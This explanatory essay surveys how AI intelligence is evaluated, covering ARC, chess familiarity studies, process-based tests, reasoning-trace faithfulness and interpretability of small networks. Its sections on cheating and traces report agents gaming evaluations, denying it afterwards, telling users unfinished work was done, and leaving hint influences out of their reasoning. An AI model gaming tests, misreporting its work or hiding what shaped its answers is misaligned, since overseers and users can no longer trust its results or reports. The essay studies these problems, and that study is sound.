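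A system that had learned the rules from the examples alone should do equally well whichever symbols the grid uses, so the drop suggests that part of the score depended on the digits. Practice on ARC is the most obvious explanation, but the model may also read digits more reliably because ordinary text contains far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation. The test was also preliminary and covered only one model, which kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

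In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic questions into templates that could generate many versions of each one. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, showed that the models of the time were sensitive to small changes in the details used to fill in a template.

*PotARCin*, from September 2026, keeps ARC-AGI-1's puzzles but changes what the model has to do with them. For each puzzle, the model must:

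- write the rule as a computer program
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

Beger and colleagues tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles on the usual task, but passed all five new tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. Some of the drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. But the models also made mistakes that are harder to explain this way, such as writing a correct program for a rule and then breaking the same rule in another answer. Nobody gave the five tasks to people, so it isn't clear how often a person who understood the rule would also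 make mistakes.

A poor result on an altered problem may also come from a bad habit. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes tests of arithmetic in unusual number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, which is 12. The models tended to go straight to an answer. Making them start with a word like "Okay" led them to reconsider their steps and improved performance by up to 60 per cent. They were more able than their first scores suggested, although a quick learner would have noticed without a prompt that the problem needed more care.

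Altered problems also don't stay useful as tests for long. The programs that generate endless new versions of ARC's puzzles for *PotARCin* are public, so a developer could use them to make practice problems.

### Private and unfamiliar tasks

ARC Prize withholds 240 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from the public. It uses half, which are fully private, to score its competitions. The other half are semi-private, because commercial models run on their developers' computers and ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there to test them, which creates some risk of a leak. A model can still practise on similar puzzles if the withheld ones come from the same family as the public ones.

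ARC Prize therefore deliberately made most of ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, with little overlap in how they work. It also published a much smaller share of the test. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one.

Unfamiliar tasks are often harder as well, so a low score is difficult to interpret. Beger and colleagues added 50 new handmade puzzles to *PotARCin*, and the same five models passed all five tasks on only 1 to 8 per cent of them, down from 21–58 per cent. The team estimates that the new puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1's, but it based this on its own members' attempts instead of a study of outside solvers. The drop therefore reflects both novelty and difficulty, in unknown proportions.

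### Chess positions at three distances from practice

Chess offers a way to estimate how familiar a task is without seeing a model's training data. Millions of recorded games show which positions are common, and a model has almost certainly read about the most common ones. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to build three sets of 500 positions:

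- *Familiar* positions come from well-known openings. Each one occurs at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of 2.7 million games between strong players.
- *Near* positions are the result of ten random legal moves by each side from the normal starting position. None of them is in the database, but they still look like openings.
- *Unfamiliar* positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces on each side scattered at random. Most would never arise in a real game.

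Each model received a position in standard text notation and had to name the best move without using tools. Stockfish then measured how much the move had weakened the model's position in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move.

| Model | Illegal moves: familiar | Near | Unfamiliar | Average loss: familiar | Near | Unfamiliar |
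|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

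(The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows score one of them and the last two rows score the other, so small differences between the two groups mean little.)

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. Even when GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made legal moves in unfamiliar positions, those moves were no better than random legal ones. Newer models improved mainly where they could draw on practice. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by about 70 per cent in familiar positions, 11 per cent in positions close to familiar ones and 6 per cent in unfamiliar positions.

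The size of the losses is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity alone. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, which learned through self-play. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss rose 14-fold, from 3.9 centipawns in its best set of positions to 53.7 in its worst. The loss for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning rose by a similar factor, 15. Either the random positions are harder for any player or they are unfamiliar to Leela too.

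Pleiss and colleagues accept this problem and put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. But the sets also differed in how often the player to move was in check, which leaves few legal moves. The player was in check in 54 per cent of the unfamiliar positions, 3.4 per cent of the near ones and 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. In the unfamiliar set, these positions accounted for 57 to 97 per cent of illegal moves, depending on the model. When the player was not in check, illegal moves still became more common as positions became less familiar, but the increase was smaller. For GPT-4o, they rose from 33 per cent in near positions to 52 per cent in unfamiliar ones.

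A length limit cut off 200 of Claude's 500 answers in the unfamiliar set. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72 to 54 per cent.

The study's most disputable conclusion is that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. Pleiss and colleagues infer this because moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77 per cent in familiar positions but by only 65 per cent in unfamiliar ones, even though the model wrote about five times as much for the unfamiliar ones. The inference goes further than the results, because average loss fell by the most centipawns in the unfamiliar positions, where there was least to remember. Reasoning also cut illegal moves there from 65 to 12 per cent, which suggests that the model was working out the consequences of the rules.

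The study included no human players and no models released after February 2026, and GPT-5 was the only model it tested with more than minimal reasoning. It is good evidence that the tested models relied heavily on familiar patterns when they answered quickly, but much weaker evidence about current models that reason at length.

### Small models with known training data

Developers of small networks can avoid guessing about earlier practice by starting each network from random weights and recording everything it trains on. Several have done this with ARC.

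Chollet and colleagues describe two such systems. CompressARC has no training before the test. It starts afresh on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples, which takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) trains on many puzzles together, including the worked examples from the test puzzles, and improves its answer through repeated passes. mvakde's network also learns from many puzzles, and mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an earlier version. A fourth system comes from *arc tiny transformer models*, a set of downloadable networks with published training totals.

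| System | Adjustable numbers in the network | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20–34% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million (disputed) | Many ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| mvakde's earlier network | 28 million | ARC puzzles | 28% | – |
| Network from *arc tiny transformer models* | 50 million | 3 billion tokens, plus training during the test | 47.75% | – |

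mvakde's newer network has twice as many layers and trained for an hour and a half, at a total cost of 67 cents. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, reports 60.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for a network that treats the puzzles as pictures and has trained on nothing else. That is close to the average person's 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles. A network that knows only ARC puzzles can therefore do about as well as a person, so a score at that level is poor evidence of general ability.

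When the training data are known, a tester can measure how much practice contributes to a score. The 50-million-parameter network scored 0.75 per cent after training on 100 million tokens, 5.1 per cent after 1.1 billion and 9 per cent after 3 billion. It reached 47.75 per cent only when it could also train during the test and generate 128 candidate answers for each puzzle, so most of its score came from work done at test time. Practice on other puzzles mattered more for mvakde's newer network, whose score fell from 44 to 20 per cent when it learned each puzzle separately.

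These systems can have outside help even when their training data are known. mvakde's network receives each cell's position in the grid, which is a prior its designer supplied, and its score dropped to 24 per cent when it had to read the puzzle as a single line of symbols. Rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles add practice that isn't included in a count of the original puzzles. A network's size can also be disputed. mvakde argues that TRM's stated size of 7 million trained numbers leaves out more than 100 million others, which may work partly as a lookup table.

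The method also doesn't work on the models people most want to assess. Testers can't use it to measure how much of GPT-6.2's 98.5 per cent score came from practice, because GPT-6.2 is a different kind of system and outsiders can't inspect its training data.

### Tasks that are new to the developers

Even a complete record of a system's training data would leave out what its developers knew. Much of the 2020 winner's score came from operations that its developers wrote by hand, guided by hundreds of public puzzles. Similarly, a tutor who knows the exam can prepare a student who has never seen a past paper, and the student's mark then partly reflects the tutor's knowledge.

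Chollet's 2019 paper sets a stricter standard, *developer-aware generalisation*, which requires a system to handle tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. ARC Prize applies this standard to its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, where it compares models to a person who arrives at its testing centre knowing nothing about the benchmark.

The standard also explains why ARC's competitions allow test-time training. According to mvakde, the rule that a test-taker mustn't know the test in advance applies to the system's designer. The system itself may learn from a puzzle's examples during the test, because the test is meant to measure that ability.

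A benchmark can fully meet this standard only once. By September 2026, every major AI company had known ARC-AGI-3's format for months. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent that month on games its developers shouldn't have seen, but they knew what kind of games to expect. A tester could also keep the kind of task secret, but then other researchers couldn't check the test, and running it on a commercial model would put the secret at risk.

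Some developers may reply that novelty is the wrong goal. If a company's model has practised every task people commonly need, its customers may not care how it does on others. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a valid objection, but want anyone who relies on it to acknowledge that the test no longer separates training from testing. A customer who wants help with ordinary bookkeeping can be satisfied with a well-practised model. The objection applies less to someone planning for a new disease or an unfamiliar kind of cyberattack, because no developer could have prepared the model for the details.

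## What do a system's actions and written reasoning show about its method?

An unfamiliar task makes it less likely that a system is repeating earlier practice, but the score still doesn't show how the system did the task. To find out, testers can study its actions and the text it wrote while working. Psychologists have long studied people in a similar way. For example, they use the items someone forgets from a list as evidence of how that person's memory works.

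### Telling people from machines

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology. They gave the same tasks to agents running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs for each model. People and agents used the same web pages, but the agents received screenshots and replied with instructions that a program turned into clicks and key presses.

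For each task, the researchers recorded one overall score and several measures of process, such as:

- in a memory task, whether the player recalls the start and end of a list better than the middle
- in a gambling game with four decks of cards, how often the player stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss
- in a sorting game whose hidden rule changes without warning, how far accuracy falls when the rule changes
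- in a planning task, how much information the player uncovers before the first move

One task was the picture grid that websites use to keep out automated programs. People and agents chose the right pictures about equally often, but they clicked on them in different patterns.

People's and agents' scores did not differ significantly on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart and measured its *AUC*, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen person's run as more human than a randomly chosen agent's run. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1. On those 13 tasks, the average AUC was 0.88 with the process measures and 0.55 with the score alone.

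That comparison exaggerates the advantage of process. The researchers chose the 13 tasks because their scores were similar, so a classifier using only scores could hardly do well on them. Across all 30 tasks, the classifier using only the score reached 0.77, and the one using process measures reached about 0.87. The process classifier also used several numbers instead of one, and some of its "process" measures were really scores for parts of a task, such as accuracy on the first items in a list.

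Differences in the test conditions may also have helped the classifier. In one task, players uncover tiles to see hidden numbers before deciding which of two rows has the higher average. The instructions for people included a warning that they would lose points for each tile they uncovered, but the agents' prompt left this out. Unless the agents could see the penalty on the screen, they had less reason to stop early, and the number of tiles uncovered was one of the process measures. Three of the four authors work for the company Proof of Human, which has an apparent commercial interest in telling people from machines.

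Even with these reservations, the study shows that equal scores can hide differences that a tester can detect from behaviour alone.

### Human-like is not the same as intelligent

A classifier that can tell people from machines doesn't show which has the better method. For example, people tend to forget the middle of a list, so a classifier can identify an agent that remembers every item equally well, but better recall is no reason to consider the agent less intelligent.

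In the same study, Rmus and colleagues measured how far each model's behaviour was from the human average on three tasks that could be presented as text. They expressed the distance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary within a group. They also recorded how many of each model's runs a classifier wrongly labelled as human.

| Model | Distance from people | Runs classified as human |
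|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, smallest version | 0.86 | 6.8% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, smallest version, after training on human process | 0.06 | 74% |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model has only 1.5 billion parameters and is far less capable than GPT-5, but even before any special training it was closer to people than GPT-5 was. Closeness to people therefore does not measure intelligence.

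The last row shows how easily a developer can train a model to match published process measures. The researchers had the model imitate people's individual choices and added a penalty for any gap between its overall habits and theirs:

penalty = sum over process measures of weight × ((model's value − human average) ÷ human standard deviation)²

Suppose people return to the same deck of cards 40 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that returns to it 80 per cent of the time is two standard deviations away, so its penalty is four times the measure's weight. Training reduces the penalty by moving the model towards 40 per cent, whether or not that is a good strategy.

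After this training, the classifier labelled 66 per cent of runs as human, averaged over five models of different sizes. The figure fell to 39 per cent when the classifier used measures left out of the training, and to 20 per cent when the models faced a different task. Most of the improvement from training on process measures therefore disappears when the test changes, much as it does with training on test questions.

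### Seven features of process

Richardson and colleagues call two systems strongly equivalent when they share seven features of process. They want to measure how much of a process each solver, human or not, carries out, rather than how closely it resembles people. They also assessed nine kinds of AI system, from simple prompting methods to coding agents and "AI scientists" that automate research. For each feature, they judged whether a system *carries it out*, *only displays it* (its output looks as if the feature were present when it isn't), or does neither.

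| Feature | What a tester looks for | Coding of the nine kinds of system |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Failed attempts that shape the final answer | All carry it out, though reasoning models do so only on hard tasks |
| Extension over time | Earlier sessions change later work, even without stored notes | All only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | The solver notices a badly posed problem and holds off from a confident answer | All only display it |
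| Feedback from the material | Results, such as a failed test, change the course of the work | Seven carry it out, two do neither |
| Framing | The solver produces or revises its own view of what matters | One only displays it, eight do neither |
| Answering to others | A good objection changes how the solver sees the problem | Four only display it, five do neither |
| Formation | Past work changes how the solver approaches the next problem | Three only display it, six do neither |

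No kind of system carries out more than two of the seven. Debate between several AI agents is an example of what Richardson and colleagues mean by display. The agents criticise one another's answers and sometimes change them, which looks like argument. But the research that Richardson and colleagues cite found that debate between similar agents adds little to a simple majority vote.

The table records the authors' reading of other people's research. They didn't run any of the systems, and several of the results follow from their definitions. For instance, they don't count anything a system reads back from its notes as carrying earlier work forward. By that rule, Otto, the man in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment who relies on a notebook, only displays a memory. Clark and Chalmers would surely object, since they argue that the notebook is part of his memory.

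The rule for framing is also hard to apply evenly. Richardson and colleagues say that every AI system they coded receives its objective from a person, and they credit none with framing. Yet in their biological example of framing, natural selection defines what counts as a good nest site or route, so the bees didn't choose their objective either.

A broader objection is that carrying out a process may not always differ from displaying it. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps by which people think a problem through is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. It compares this imitation with the fast, habitual thinking that people do much of the time. Richardson and colleagues partly agree, since they credit reasoning models with real trial and revision when a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps.

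### Four audits that nobody has run

To replace these judgements with measurements, Richardson and colleagues propose four *process audits*, which testers could give to people and machines alike:

- **Badly posed problem.** The tester sets a question that lacks the information for a single answer but is worded as if it had one. The solver earns credit for noticing, for considering other ways to frame the problem and for holding off from a confident answer.
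- **Change partway through.** The tester introduces new information during the task and checks whether the solver revises its approach.
- **Challenge.** The tester disputes the solver's current answer. The solver earns credit for dealing with the substance of the objection, but not for simply giving in or writing more.
- **Return.** The solver meets the same or a related problem in a later session, without its stored record of the first. The tester checks whether it repeats an earlier failure.

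Richardson and colleagues present no results from people or machines for their proposal, though they point to existing benchmarks that cover parts of three of the audits. They also don't set how much each feature should count towards a total, and nobody has shown that two testers would give the same run the same marks.

The first audit shows how difficult the marking could be. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) examined how reasoning models handled questions with a necessary fact left out. Most models raised the possibility early in their reasoning that the question had no answer, but they seldom declined to answer it. A tester who reads the reasoning would give them credit for noticing the problem, while one who reads only the answer would give them none. (Those models are now old, so the result says little about current ones.)

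The fourth audit is informative only for people and for systems that change their own weights as they work. If a model's weights stay fixed and the tester removes its notes, the model can't carry anything from the first session into the second, so the tester knows the result in advance.

### Does intelligence need all seven?

Even if the marks were reliable, the features might not be necessary for intelligence. A person who can no longer form lasting memories may still reason well for an hour. An accountant who solves every problem a manager assigns but never chooses one does little framing. Most people would call both intelligent.

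Richardson and colleagues can reply that they treat the match as a matter of degree and define intelligence as the activity itself. But that definition makes their claim partly a choice about how to use the word "intelligence". They also accept the odd consequence that a solver with a worse answer can get the higher process score if its process is fuller.

The audits could still be useful, since a doctor or an engineer would want to know whether a system notices missing information. But nobody has tested whether audit scores predict performance on new tasks better than ordinary scores do.

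### What 160 replays showed

Researchers have used records of behaviour to find out why systems fail. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from ARC-AGI-3 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Staff first wrote down a correct strategy for each game, then had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. After checking the findings by hand, they identified three recurring errors.

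The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By the sixth move, Opus had correctly described both the turning and the paint in its reasoning, but it never combined them into a plan.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. In their reasoning, they compared the games to *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and many others, and they often built a complete theory of how to play from a slight resemblance. GPT-5.5 treated one game, which is about combining keys, as a version of *Breakout* and wasted its moves as a result.

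The third error was to finish a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that this didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the semi-private games. These scores suggest only that both failed, but the replays show that they tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to stick to it. In a game based on reflections, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering other games. A developer might try to make Opus test its theories sooner and GPT-5.5 commit to one.

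ARC Prize gives examples of each error but doesn't count how often each occurred, so the comparison depends on how ARC Prize interpreted the replays. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the standard tests. ARC Prize got it from separate runs designed to draw out fuller explanations, and asking for them may have changed how the model played. Later models score so much higher that these errors may no longer be typical.

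### Passing without a sound method

The ka59 result is a small example of a misleading pass. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) looked for such passes in office-style tasks. They gave agents a library of written procedures, only some of which applied to the task. Besides checking the final result, they scored whether an agent chose the right procedures, followed the important steps, did them in a valid order and checked its work. Some agents chose the wrong procedure or skipped steps, then passed by trial and error.

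The researchers then tested whether these process scores were useful for selecting training data. They took two small models and trained one version of each on records of runs selected only for passing, and another on records of passing runs that also had high process scores.

| Training | Smaller model, tasks passed | Larger model, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 14% |
| Runs that passed | 6% | 18% |
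| Runs that passed with a sound process | 24% | 32% |

The test used kinds of task that weren't in the training set, so the process scores apparently captured something that carried over to new tasks and that a pass alone had missed. But the numbers are small; the gap between 6 and 24 per cent is only nine passes if these results come from the same 50 test cases the researchers used elsewhere in the study. "Sound process" here also meant following a procedure someone else had written, which is useful in an office but is a narrow part of intelligence.

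Other measures of behaviour have little to do with success. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reorganised the instructions for 82 tasks without changing their content. Instead of one long file, agents received a short one that pointed to several others. With the new layout, agents consulted an average of 3.85 resources per run, up from 1.18, but passed only 17 more of 410 trials. A tester who used the number of resources consulted to judge thoroughness would mainly have been measuring how the files were laid out.

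### Passing by cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules or exploiting a fault in it. How a tester treats these passes can matter more than anything else about the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and it calculated the result in three ways:

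| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly, so counting the run as a failure may be too harsh. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

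The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The rates in its cybersecurity tests included 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models, the share ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

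A pass rate should be reported with a cheating rate. Suppose two models each pass 70 per cent of a test, and every run with cheating counts as a pass. If they cheated at the two extreme rates, one would have passed about 69 per cent of the runs honestly and the other only 7 per cent. Real tests won't match this example, because cheating depends on the task and the wording of the instructions, and organisations define it differently.

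Measuring that rate requires examining the process. Testers usually rely on people or AI judges to read the logs, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds tasks in which a program can detect certain kinds of cheating. This makes the count more reliable for those kinds, but it can't rule out others that the designers didn't anticipate.

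Asking a model what it did is no substitute for examining its actions and reasoning. The Next Web reports that most of the models in the institute's tests would not admit to cheating afterwards. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misreported their success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use. In one of these cases, the agent's reasoning mentioned a piece of work it had failed to finish, but its summary for the user listed the work as done.

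### Testing a reasoning trace with a hint

In that session, the reasoning described the system's actions more accurately than the summary did. Testers can't assume this is always true. They usually check a trace's faithfulness by introducing something that influences the system's behavior and seeing whether the trace mentions it.

Suppose a model chooses a bishop move in a chess position. The tester presents the position again with a hint, a note claiming that a grandmaster would move the knight, and the model switches to the knight. The hint very probably changed its choice. The model's reasoning is faithful in this respect if it mentions the hint, but if it mentions only controlling the centre of the board, it leaves out the likely cause. The faithfulness rate is the share of such changed answers in which the reasoning mentions the hint. If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning mentions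 them in 50, the rate is 25 per cent.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged the hints they used in their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful traces, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation may still be incomplete.

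Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, averaging 53.9 per cent when the hint was an answer suggested by the user.

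These percentages are inexact because they depend on a judgement about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A trace might mention the user's suggestion but describe the same answer as reached independently. Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 changed answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The gap between Chen's 25 per cent and Young's 89.9 per cent may therefore partly reflect differences in judging as well as differences between the models.

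A tester who can read only a model's final answer will miss many influences that its full reasoning would reveal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. In another 11.8 per cent, neither mentioned it.

Models may also be less likely to acknowledge hints that help them. Young describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is a problem for process evaluation, because a tester needs to know whether help led to a right answer when deciding how much credit the system deserves.

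### What a trace can still show

A hint test covers only the influence that the tester planted. A reasoning trace that includes every hint could still leave out other influences, such as a partly memorized solution from the training data. A trace that omits a hint may still describe the rest of the work accurately.

Other researchers therefore change the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after they alter a crucial step, that step probably wasn't producing the answer. The results vary widely between tasks. Richardson and colleagues conclude from this research that written reasoning is most likely to contribute to the answer when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. In those cases, what the model is doing is also harder to conceal, although the reasoning can still omit some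 influences.

Grading the reasoning can also teach a model to keep misbehaving without mentioning it in the text. This is one reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought.

A tester can check a system's written reasoning against its actions. If the system states a theory in its trace, the tester can work out what it would do next if it were using that theory, and compare this with what it does. In ka59, Opus's reasoning contained a false theory about clicking, and its repeated clicks on the second level fitted that theory. This agreement is better evidence of how Opus was playing than the explanation alone. If Opus had written about clicking but started to push shapes into place, the tester would have had good reason to trust the moves over the text.

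## Can a network's internal workings show how it got an answer?

A tester can compare a model's theory with its moves only if the model writes the theory down. Leela's chess network writes nothing, and a language model does much of its computation without putting it into words. Anyone with a network's weights can examine that computation directly, and researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to use it to work out what procedure the network follows.

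### Reading a pattern and changing it

While a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that seems to carry specific information. They then change only that pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers suppressed the model's internal pattern for Texas and switched on one for California, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland.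 The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that change, although the researchers also found signs of such a shortcut working alongside the two steps.

Finding a pattern in a network's activations is weaker evidence of how it got an answer than changing the pattern and seeing whether the answer changes. The usual tool for finding a pattern is a *probe*, a simple program that learns to read a particular piece of information from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it, just as a student's notes may contain the right formula even though the student guessed the answer.

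Researchers should predict the specific effect of an intervention, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any network. If Claude had merely stopped answering "Austin", the researchers would have learned much less.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The most complete explanations come from small networks that do a single task. A popular task is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these pairs right and most of the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the same pairs, it got nearly all the others right too.

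The network had learned to add angles. On an ordinary clock, its method for 10 + 3 would work like this:

1. Place each number on a circle. Measured from 12, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. Combine them with the rules for adding angles. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That is the position at 30 degrees.
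3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that position. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

On a clock with 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so their scores would be almost equal. The network therefore used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number after it scores about −2.

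Nanda and colleagues then tested this explanation by removing the components that belonged to the five circles, and the network did no better than guessing. It did slightly better than before when they instead removed the other 95 per cent.

Another network can get the same answers in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. One used the clock method, which multiplies using *attention*, the part of a network that controls how information moves between positions in the input. The other had no working version of attention and instead averaged the two numbers' positions on the clock. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 lies on the same line. The network only has to identify the line, which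 is like finding the right slice of a pizza.

The pizza method works poorly when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. The network made up for this by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

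With all their circles in place, both networks were always right, but two other measurements separated them:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance (near 1 if confidence doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetry (near 100% if a small shift in either number's position has the same effect) | 33% | 99% |

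The distance measure needs only the scores that the network gives to the possible answers, so a tester could calculate it without looking inside the network. But someone had to understand the pizza method first to know that the distance between the numbers was worth checking.

Researchers disagree about how different these methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various networks share one abstract algorithm. Clock and pizza can count as two methods or as two versions of one, depending on how abstractly the tester describes them. Marr's levels were meant to make this kind of choice explicit.

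A network's method can also stay hidden because researchers use the wrong tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply on a clock face turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴ (after subtracting sevens), so a network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. Earlier analysis missed this because it used mathematics suited to addition, which made the networks seem to rely on every possible circle at once.

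### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized large language models represent numbers as points on a helix. They proposed that the models do ordinary addition with a version of the clock method.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits and the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

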